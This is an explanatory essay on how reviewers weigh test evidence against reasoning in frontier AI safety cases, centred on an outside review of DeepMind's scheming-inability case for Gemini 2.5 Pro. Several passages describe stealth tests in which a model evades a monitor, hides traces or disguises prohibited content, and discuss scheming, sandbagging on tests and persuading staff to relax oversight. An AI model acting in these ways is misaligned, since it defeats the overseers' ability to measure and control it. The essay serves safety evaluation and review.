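# Weighing arguments against test evidence in AI safety cases

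## What a safety case is and what supports its claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft have had them for decades. Since about 2024, developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have been moving towards similar documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a separate party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses the result to decide whether the system goes ahead. The reviewer's main task is to decide how much weight to give the test results, which are usually solid but limited in scope, and how much to give the case's conclusions about the world, which rest mostly on reasoning.

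Both "safe enough" and "stated setting" matter in the definition. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) points out that absolute safety is unobtainable and that nobody can argue for safety without a context, since even a house-brick is dangerous if used wrongly. For an AI model, the context includes who has access and which safeguards are running. Buhl and colleagues add that the case has to be about an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and it could be true of a dangerous model. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

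### A braking system as an example

Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, worked through a small case in 1995 for an experimental computer-aided braking system in a car. Three programs each calculate how hard to brake. The simplest makes the pressure proportional to the driver's push on the pedal, and the two more elaborate ones add anti-lock braking. A monitor takes the most elaborate answer available and falls back on a simpler one if nothing arrives. One strand of the case, much simplified, looks like this:

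- Claim: the brakes will not respond out of proportion to what the driver asks for.
- Argument: three programs can each supply the brake pressure, so if one fails the monitor uses another.
- Evidence: a study of 66 ways in which the data passing between the parts could go wrong, and a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of faults that would produce the hazard.

The fault tree exposed a gap in the argument. The fallback works when a program goes silent, but if one of the elaborate programs delivers a wrong number, the monitor passes it on, and that one fault is enough to cause the hazard. So the engineers required the elaborate programs to "fail silent", producing nothing rather than something wrong, and the simplest program to be especially dependable. Nobody had to drive the car to find this gap, and even a lot of data on how often the hardware breaks would not have revealed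 it.

A full case stacks many such steps, with the claim of one step supporting a wider claim above it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, stresses that the result is never a proof, because engineers cannot test every path through even a moderately complex program or foresee every circumstance it will meet. The arguments are "inductive", meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby also found no generally accepted method for grading an inductive argument, so much depends on the reviewer's judgement.

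### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Rushby dates them to the years after the 1957 Windscale accident, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. The early ones were narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American type of reactor whose emergency shutdown ran on computers. The engineers realised that they had no good way to fit computers into the safety case, so they began to require an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

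Other industries mostly adopted safety cases later, after disasters or upheavals. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. British railway operators had to produce them from 1994, after privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence wrote them into its procurement standard in 1996. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compares British practice in six industries, including civil aviation and car-making.

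It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Rushby notes that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, but much else about the industry changed in those years. Sujan and colleagues still saw a need for research on whether the method works. There has also been at least one well-known failure. In 2004 and 2005 contractors produced a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and in September 2006 a Nimrod was lost after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the review of the loss, recalled a large amount of paperwork that declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. He called this "paper safety". The example matters to reviewers because the Nimrod's safety case had the right form.

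The idea of a safety case reached AI through the laboratories' own safety policies. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases. By then, some companies had made early commitments. Anthropic had sketched "affirmative cases" for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case part of one of its levels of protection.

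Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case, which covers one model, from a safety policy, which covers all of a company's models. The safety case also has to justify the policy by explaining why a model that stays below the policy's thresholds is safe enough, so a developer has to show more than that it followed its own rules.

By 2026 the practice had moved on, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for published risk reports and outside review of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases, which OpenAI thinks are still far off, an "aspirational north star". In Britain, where the method began,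 no law requires any of this for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

Some specialists in the older field think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. This seems right about aerospace, but it is less clear how far an AI developer could follow the example today, since training produces a model's abilities without anyone specifying them part by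 part. That probably explains why AI safety cases rely so heavily on tests, and why it matters so much what claims those tests can support.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four kinds, and most later work uses the same names for them.

- An inability argument: the model lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm, in any setting it could realistically be in.
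- A control argument: safeguards and oversight would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.
- A trustworthiness argument: the model would not try to cause the harm, although it could.
- A deference argument: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger, because an inability argument fails once the model has the ability. In practice the kinds of argument overlap, and Anthropic already combines several. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes numbered claims about what its models can do in secret, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would catch them.

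### Narrow claims and broad claims

Suppose a developer gives a model 60 attempts at breaking out of a sealed test environment, and the model fails every time. "The model failed 60 of 60 trials" is a narrow claim, which is a claim about what somebody observed under test. Unless the scoring or the records are wrong, it is about as well supported as a claim can be. But the board has to decide whether to release the model, and for that they need something like "the model could not cause severe harm". This is a broad claim, which is a claim about the world that goes beyond the tests.

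The distance between the two is easy to underestimate. Clymer and colleagues set out the standard structure of an inability argument, and it has six steps:

1. A team of testers has identified the ways in which the model, or someone using it, could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed tasks such that a model unable to do the tasks could not cause the harm in any of those ways.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after extra training aimed at them.
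4. That extra training reliably brings out what the model can do.
5. The model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The testers are good enough at finding dangerous strategies, compared with the people and models they are worried about.

Only step 3 is a test result in the ordinary sense. The other five steps are judgements, some supported by their own evidence. Clymer and colleagues single out step 6 as hard to justify, because testers are unlikely to anticipate everything, including the software users may later build around the model.

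The thresholds widen the gap between test results and the broad claim. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use. No developer can run enough trials to observe such rates directly, and nobody would want to run trials that caused catastrophes. The broad claim therefore has to rely on reasoning, and a reviewer who refused to count reasoning at all could never approve a model or say how dangerous a rejected one was.

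The difference between facts and argument in a safety case, though, is one of degree. Kelly calls argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained". Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case template for the second fault, because it places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between them. Even the 60 failed trials bear on safety only if the tasks resemble the real danger and the model performed as well as it could. AISI makes the same point about red teams, the groups that developers ask to attack their safeguards. A red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence for the safeguard only if there is reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed.

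Arguments also rely on measurable facts. The fault tree in the braking example counts as evidence, but it is reasoning from facts about components. Similarly, an argument that a model could not copy itself out of a data centre within a day may involve no test of the model, but it uses the size of the model's files and the capacity of the network link, which people can measure. An argument is stronger when it relies on many such facts and they matter to its conclusion.

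### Priors, likelihood ratios and defeaters

Two terms from statistics and one from the study of argument make it easier to state how much a piece of support should count.

A prior is the probability, or spread of probabilities, that someone holds before counting the evidence. Before the 60 trials, one reviewer may think a breakout unlikely because the developer's previous model was nowhere near managing it, while another may think it quite likely because a rival's model of similar strength did it last month. The same 60 failed attempts should leave them with different final opinions. A prior is different from the burden of proof, which is a rule about who must do the persuading. A reviewer can treat a system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, while privately expecting it to be safe.

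A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the model cannot break out, it is certain to fail all 60 trials. If it could break out half the time, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be about one in a billion billion, so the trials practically rule that possibility out. But if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 60 failures are still 94% probable, and the trials barely distinguish it from a model that cannot break out. A model that recognised the test and held back would also fail all 60, so the trials don't distinguish it either. A broad claim can be false in many ways, and the same test can provide very strong evidence against some of them and almost none against others.

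A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Examples are the wrong number that the brake monitor misses and the possibility that the model recognised the test. "AI is unpredictable" is too vague to be a defeater, because nobody could say what would answer it. The braking engineers answered their defeater by changing the design. An AI developer might run another test or add a safeguard. If neither removes the doubt, the reviewer has to give less weight to every claim that depends on the doubtful step.

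## Separating what was tested from what is argued

Before deciding how much each part of a safety case should count, a reviewer has to know which parts somebody observed and which parts somebody reasoned out. This is often hard to see, because in a typical diagram a test result and a guess sit in identical boxes. So the first task of a review is to take the case apart and label the pieces:

1. Write the top claim out in full. Name the system, the setting, the harm and how long the claim should hold. Where the developer has left one of these open, leave a visible gap.
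2. List every claim beneath the top one, including claims that the argument needs but nobody wrote down.
3. Mark each claim as measured, cited from elsewhere, argued by analogy or assumed.

The unwritten claims in step 2 usually concern how the parts fit together. If a developer argues that a model is safe by listing five dangers and dealing with each, the case also needs the claim that there are no other dangers.

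A claim counts as measured if somebody observed it on the system in question and the reviewer can find the record. It counts as cited if it rests on other people's work, and the reviewer should open that work and write down what it supports. It counts as an argument by analogy if it applies what people know about one thing to another, such as applying what they know about human employees to AI agents, or about a practice task to the real one. Any other claim is an assumption. Calculations don't need a separate label, because the reviewer can label their inputs.

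If a claim seems to need two labels, it is usually two claims, and the reviewer should split it. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes a similar routine among engineers who write security cases. They break claims down until they can attach evidence, such as a test result or a code review report, and they put each assumption in its own marked box.

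*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of step in an argument. A developer can divide a claim into parts (decomposition), connect a claim to a piece of evidence (evidence incorporation), or replace a claim with one that is easier to support (substitution). A developer might, for instance, replace "the model cannot help a hacker" with "the model fails these hacking tasks". Substitutions deserve the most attention when separating what was tested from what is argued, since they tend to contain an analogy or an assumption. In the paper's example of a case about cyberattacks, the doubt comes from evidence that people would not follow an emergency protocol under pressure. Even if every test result were correct, the assumption that the tests were representative would still fail.

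*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence more finely than the four labels do, into types that include empirical (from testing and red-teaming), comparative (from benchmarks) and mechanistic (explaining how a model produces its behavior). Those types are useful for describing the evidence a developer has, but the four labels also identify the claims that have no evidence.

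### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It addressed scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing aims the developer did not intend. They made an inability argument, so they did not have to show that the model was well-intentioned. Google has since released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, so the test results are out of date, but the argument is still useful for practice.

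DeepMind's scheming inability safety case is also one of the few that outsiders have publicly critiqued. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed it with little help from DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases in which the developer should answer every credible doubt. Robin Bloomfield, who devised the method with Rushby, was on the team.

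DeepMind's argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to evade oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's own deployment. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests for both. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model must notice the limit and change the setting to finish its task.

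The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Its second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. DeepMind needs only one of the inabilities to hold, so the argument would still work for a later model that was highly aware of its situation, as long as its stealth stayed weak.

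That shortcut depends entirely on the first branch, which the reviewers doubt. A stealthy model with no awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. A model that has awareness but lacks stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly alongside people who approve of it. If either is possible, a model that lacks one ability could still be dangerous, so the reviewers recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both.

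Beneath the two branches are eight claims. The reviewers did not use the four labels, but their findings settle most of them:

| Claim | Support | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus", with two sources | Cited |
| Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people, so a model would need top human-level stealth | "Threat modelling and examples" | Argued by analogy |
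| Staff will oversee AI agents at least as closely as people | Not established | Assumed |
| AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight | Not established | Assumed |
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Design of the tasks | Argued by analogy |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Test results and human comparisons | Measured |
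| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Design of the tasks | Argued by analogy |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Test results | Measured |

Only two of the eight claims are measured, and both belong to the second branch. The first branch, which sets how much ability would be dangerous, contains no measurements, so better tests would not change that half of the argument.

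The first branch can still be valuable, because the labels don't measure quality. A good analogy can be worth more than a bad test. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether each part of a case is "tethered" to fact. A direct measurement of the system may provide that connection when little is uncertain. Developers facing a great deal of uncertainty may have only theoretical arguments, which also need to be tethered to fact.

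### A top claim wider than the argument

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that a model X, in some deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, Phuong and colleagues mostly write about severe harm "via scheming", which is much narrower. A misaligned model could do damage without hiding anything, for instance if it openly pursued a mistaken goal learned in training, or if many copies of it went wrong in the same way at once.

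The reviewers, who had some clarification from Phuong before they started, understood the wide wording as deliberate, because DeepMind was assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Much of the case therefore depends on the oversight rather than the tests. To that extent it is a control argument, and a reviewer who treated it purely as an inability argument would spend most of their time on the wrong evidence.

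The details of the top claim were also mostly missing:

- System: "the model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails.
- Setting: the case covers "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome.
- Harm: DeepMind gave examples, including persuasion and cyberoffence, but no threshold. The reviewers had to set one, using a British government scale and a New York law. They chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
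- Duration: DeepMind meant the case to cover immediate successors of the model within four months, but named no measurable sign that it had expired. Meanwhile the company had every reason to improve the abilities in question, since planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

The full claim, with its gaps left visible, would be something like "Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to (which tools?), used by (which teams?) under (what oversight?), could not, by scheming, cause more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident within the next four months." This is less impressive than the original, but a reviewer can see what would contradict it.

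A reviewer should also ask what decision the case supports. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests that the case played a role in the decision to deploy. But the September 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to support deployment or was only research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their criticisms, such as the lack of numerical risk targets, are too harsh. The mismatch between the diagram and the text would be a fault either way.

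### Whether people under oversight can cause severe harm

DeepMind sets the bar at top human-level stealth by comparing models with employees. Companies already watch their staff, and DeepMind thinks this has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. So a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. In the diagram, the supporting claim is that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and the evidence for it is "threat modelling and examples".

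The reviewers looked for the threat modelling and the examples and found one short paragraph with no case studies, worked examples or data. They concluded that the premise was an "intuitive analogy".

They then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a change that the usual controls did not stop, and it took no skill at concealment.

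Only CrowdStrike contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it was thinking of sabotage. But an insider who wanted to crash millions of computers could have sent out much the same update and called it a mistake afterwards, which would take access and some technical knowledge but not exceptional stealth. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader deliberately hid enormous positions from his employer, which is probably the closest parallel of the three.

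The remaining claim is roughly that ordinary oversight makes severe harm by insiders rare. This is plausible and has some value in a safety case, but it does not support a threshold as high as top human-level stealth, particularly for AI agents, which may have far more opportunities to cause harm than any one employee. In their later study, Barrett and colleagues applied DeepMind's case to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and withdrew the oversight premise they had inherited from it.

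### Sources that support a weaker claim

The other premise of the first branch is that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind supports this by appealing to "expert consensus" and citing two sources, both of which the reviewers checked. The first, a 2022 essay by Cotra, describes how a model might learn to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training and deployment. This supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but Cotra does not establish how much or how to measure it. The second, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also connects awareness with deception, but it discusses failures that require no awareness as well, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. DeepMind cited the paper for the connection with deception and did not mention the failures that require no awareness.

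DeepMind also cited three papers to show that researchers disagree about what level and type of awareness matters. Two of them are mainly about measurement, and their results suggest that awareness increases with model size. Neither identifies the level at which awareness becomes dangerous. The third is more relevant to DeepMind's threshold because it connects self-knowledge to action, but it supports the threshold only in part.

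The reviewers think these sources together show at most that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. That isn't enough to support the top claim, because the tests check for "basic" awareness. A model that could do severe harm with less awareness than that, or with none, could fail every test and still be dangerous.

### The doubts DeepMind listed itself

The faults in this case are easy to list partly because DeepMind laid it out so clearly. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and they commend DeepMind for releasing the tests. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind.

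DeepMind had already identified 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including the speed at which AI agents act, the chance that companies will oversee them less closely to save money, and the small number of people behind the human comparisons. DeepMind's own list lacked two important defeaters: that the top claim was too broad, and that nobody had shown how well ordinary oversight works.

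A developer can list a doubt about its safety case, called a defeater, without answering it. DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold for the near future. It didn't estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. When a developer admits a defeater but doesn't answer it, the claim it challenges is labelled an assumption.

### Signs that a claim is argued although it looks evidenced

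Some warning signs are visible before a reviewer has checked a single source:

- The support is the name of an activity, such as "threat modelling" or "expert consensus", and there is no document, incident or record to open.
- The wording gets firmer on the way up. DeepMind's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable", and by the top of the diagram this has become "could not". No extra evidence came in between.
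- The important words have no threshold. Without a definition of "basic" awareness, hardly any observation could show that the claim is wrong.
- The evidence is attached directly to a claim, with no explanation of why it supports it. DeepMind did this with the claim that its stealth tasks reflect real scheming. A description of the tasks shows what they contain, and somebody still has to argue that real scheming would take the same skills.
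- The claim includes a condition that nobody tested. The reviewers consider "even if misaligned" untestable.

Another sign appears only over time, when later documents use the conclusion without the word "argued". In the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google presents its tests as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low because the models have limited situational awareness. The tests are evidence about awareness, but the step from there to harm is the first branch of the argument. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google is more candid at first, writing "we have argued" that models need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Later in the same report, tests by outsiders show that the model has a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google responds that severe harm is very unlikely because the model is not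 capable enough of stealth and situational awareness, but this reassurance depends on the argument.

By April 2026, an inference of this kind had become part of a rule. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model counts as an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the listed capability levels, one of which now covers stealth and situational awareness. Google lowered the threshold for that level from top human-level stealth to the ability to circumvent "basic oversight mechanisms", which partly meets the reviewers' objection. The rule still relies on an argument that models below the level cannot do much harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section for the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks, and a reviewer could start the labelling there.

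## Weighing a test result

Two measured claims can differ greatly in how much they support the claim above them. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of a result if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

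odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also comes out positive for 10% of healthy people. In the example, 1% of the population has the disease. A positive result is ten times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, so the likelihood ratio is 10. A positive result therefore raises the odds of having the disease from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. When psychologists asked people questions like this, the answers averaged 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that people instead judge how strongly the result supports the diagnosis. Safety case reviewers can make the same mistake when a test result strongly supports a claim that was improbable to begin with.

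The opposite mistake is to credit a test with confidence that was there already. If a reviewer was 95% sure that a small model could not design a weapon, and is 96% sure after the tests, the tests have contributed very little. For this reason, Assurance 2.0 uses "confirmation measures", which compare confidence before and after the evidence. One, which Keynes proposed in 1921, is the log-ratio measure:

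log [probability of the claim given the evidence / probability of the claim before it]

A positive score means that the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative score means it counts against the claim. Another measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, comes from Good and Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000) lists both among the more or less standard measures, but treats the plain difference between the two probabilities as the most standard.

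The choice of measure can affect how strong a result looks. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an expert who moves from "neutral" (50%) to "confident" (90%). This change scores 0.26 on Keynes' measure, which the paper calls "rather lukewarm". But nobody who starts at 50% can score more than 0.30, because the probability can at most double. On Good's measure, which has no upper limit, the same change scores 0.95, for a likelihood ratio of 9. The likelihood ratio is probably the better guide for claims that are fairly plausible from the start. Using it also requires the reviewer to estimate how probable the result would be if the claim were false, which is easy to forget.

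Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful", and they advise applying the measures to the useful claim. Their distinction is close to the one between narrow and broad claims. They illustrate the danger with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This narrow claim about damage was correct, but it did not support putting armour on the fuselage, because planes with badly damaged engines had not come back. Few holes in the engines was what one would expect if engine hits were fatal, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where returning planes had fewer holes.

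### What 60 failures show about the tasks

The model discussed earlier failed all 60 of its attempts to break out of a sealed test environment, but its true success rate on these tasks could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. A true rate above about 5% would therefore produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

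If no trial succeeded, the "rule of three" approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate as 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 300 trials with no successes give a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in ten million requires 30 million such trials.

A bound of 5% is not very reassuring if the model will have many opportunities to break out. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 55% chance of failing all 60 trials, but it would break out about 100 times in 10,000 attempts.

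The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty attempts might be ten attempts at each of six tasks. If the model either can or cannot do a given task, the repeats add no information, and the developer has only six trials. The bound then rises from 5% to 39%.

DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that nine of them required the model to discover the same thing, that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. If the tests were random draws from a larger pool of awareness tasks, failing all 11 would put the model's success rate in that pool below 24% with 95% confidence, while failing three would only put it below 63%.

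### What the same failures show about deployment

The broad claim is that the model could not break out in deployment. If this is true, the model should fail all 60 trials. But a scoring error could record a failure as a success, or one of the tasks could be easier than a real breakout, so suppose that the probability of 60 recorded failures is 0.95 if the claim is true.

If the broad claim is false, the model can break out, and something else must explain why it failed the tests. Perhaps the testers prompted it badly, it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or the tasks required a skill that a real breakout does not. Suppose the reviewer assigns a probability of 0.3 to a capable model failing anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. A reviewer who started at even odds should now be 76% confident in the claim, which leaves almost a one in four chance that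 the model could break out.

If the reviewer had good reason to put the chance of a misleading pass at 0.05, the ratio would be 19, and even odds would rise to 95%. The other number hardly matters, since raising it from 0.95 to 1 only moves the first ratio from 3.2 to 3.3. So a reviewer with limited time should spend it finding out how a capable model could have failed.

A reviewer's final confidence also depends on how confident they were before seeing the result. With the ratio of 3.2, a reviewer who began at 90% ends at 97%, and one who began at 10% ends at 26%.

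### Why more trials stop helping

A natural response to a result of 76% is to run more trials. This helps only if the capable model failed by chance. Some causes of failure affect every trial alike, such as a prompt that never brings out the ability. Let m be the probability that a cause of this kind is present, and r the rate at which a capable model would succeed if it is absent. Then:

probability that a capable model fails all n trials = m + (1 − m) × (1 − r)^n

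The second term shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate, but m stays the same. The table uses r = 10% and even prior odds on the broad claim.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on success rate at these tasks | Confidence in the broad claim, m = 0.3 | Confidence in the broad claim, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 91% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 76% | 95% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 76% | 95% |

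Increasing the trials from 60 to 600 makes the bound on the narrow claim ten times tighter but raises confidence in the broad claim by less than one percentage point. With m at 0.3, no number of trials can raise that confidence above 76%. Even this limit is slightly too high, because the table keeps the chance of a clean record from an incapable model at 0.95, and a longer run leaves more room for a scoring error.

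Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general version of this result. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim is true. After 60 failures in this example (with m at 0.3), another 60 are 99.9% probable, so observing them changes almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend "diverse" evidence, such as following successful tests of a program with static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

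Suppose a different kind of test also had a 0.3 chance of misleading, for unrelated reasons. The two ratios would multiply to about 10, raising confidence to 91%. In practice the reasons are often related, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

Engineers have met this limit in conventional software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their work of twenty years earlier, when the length of feasible testing limited what engineers could claim. Faster and cheaper computers had since made very extensive simulated testing possible, so other doubts became more important, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if each output was correct.

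### How reviewers graded DeepMind's tests

The external reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case weighed its tests in much this spirit, but without numbers. They asked three questions about the stealth tests and the awareness tests:

- Proxy validity: do the tests reasonably capture the ability in question?
- Performance: do the results robustly show that the model does badly on them?
- Transfer: how far do the results support a claim that the model lacks the ability in deployment?

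They then graded the support on a five-step scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, "mixed or neutral", and disconfirmation. For both abilities, the reviewers of DeepMind's case found moderate confirmation of the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak confirmation of the broad claim that it lacked the ability in a form that would matter in deployment.

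Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, remove the traces and avoid later detection. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A very stealthy model should do much better at both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A third test involved strategic rule-breaking over a long task, and a model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers thought the remaining two, if anything, counted weakly against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

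The awareness test results also had rival explanations. A model could fail because it gave up early or used its tools badly. Most tests lasted only a single session, so they would miss any awareness that a model builds up through memory or repeated interaction.

The reviewers said they did not publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests captured the right abilities and whether the results carried over to deployment. The two team members who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but reported that "the outputs were not directly useful". They still recommend attempting it if time permits.

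The third reason seems weaker than the other two. Doubts about validity and transfer concern whether a capable model could have failed anyway, so the 0.3 can account for them. The first reason is harder to answer, since nobody has good data on how often capable models fail such tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about AI and cyberattacks, also leaves open whether the numerical results justify the work.

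Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using a fixed score to decide whether evidence is good enough, but suggest "what if" calculations to sharpen qualitative judgements. This is a sensible compromise. For example, a reviewer can work backwards from the confidence needed for release. Suppose that is 99%, and the reviewer starts at even odds that the system is safe. The likelihood ratio must then be at least 99, so the chance that an unsafe system passes the test can be no more than about 1%. The reviewer may not know whether the true chance is 10% or 40%, but it is usually clear that nobody has shown it to be below 1%.

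### What makes a misleading pass more likely

The most common cause is poor elicitation, where testers do too little to bring out the model's full ability. A failed test then gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The bound can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people keep finding better prompts and building better tools around it.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that this makes it circular to rely on failed tests. A model that could think even a little strategically would be able to fail tests of its awareness on purpose, and it would have a reason to. A developer who treats the failures as evidence of inability is therefore assuming that the model lacks the ability the tests are supposed to measure. In the formula, m is highest for the models that a reviewer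 most needs to catch. The reviewers also expect stealth tests to be useful only for a limited time, since a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat them by definition.

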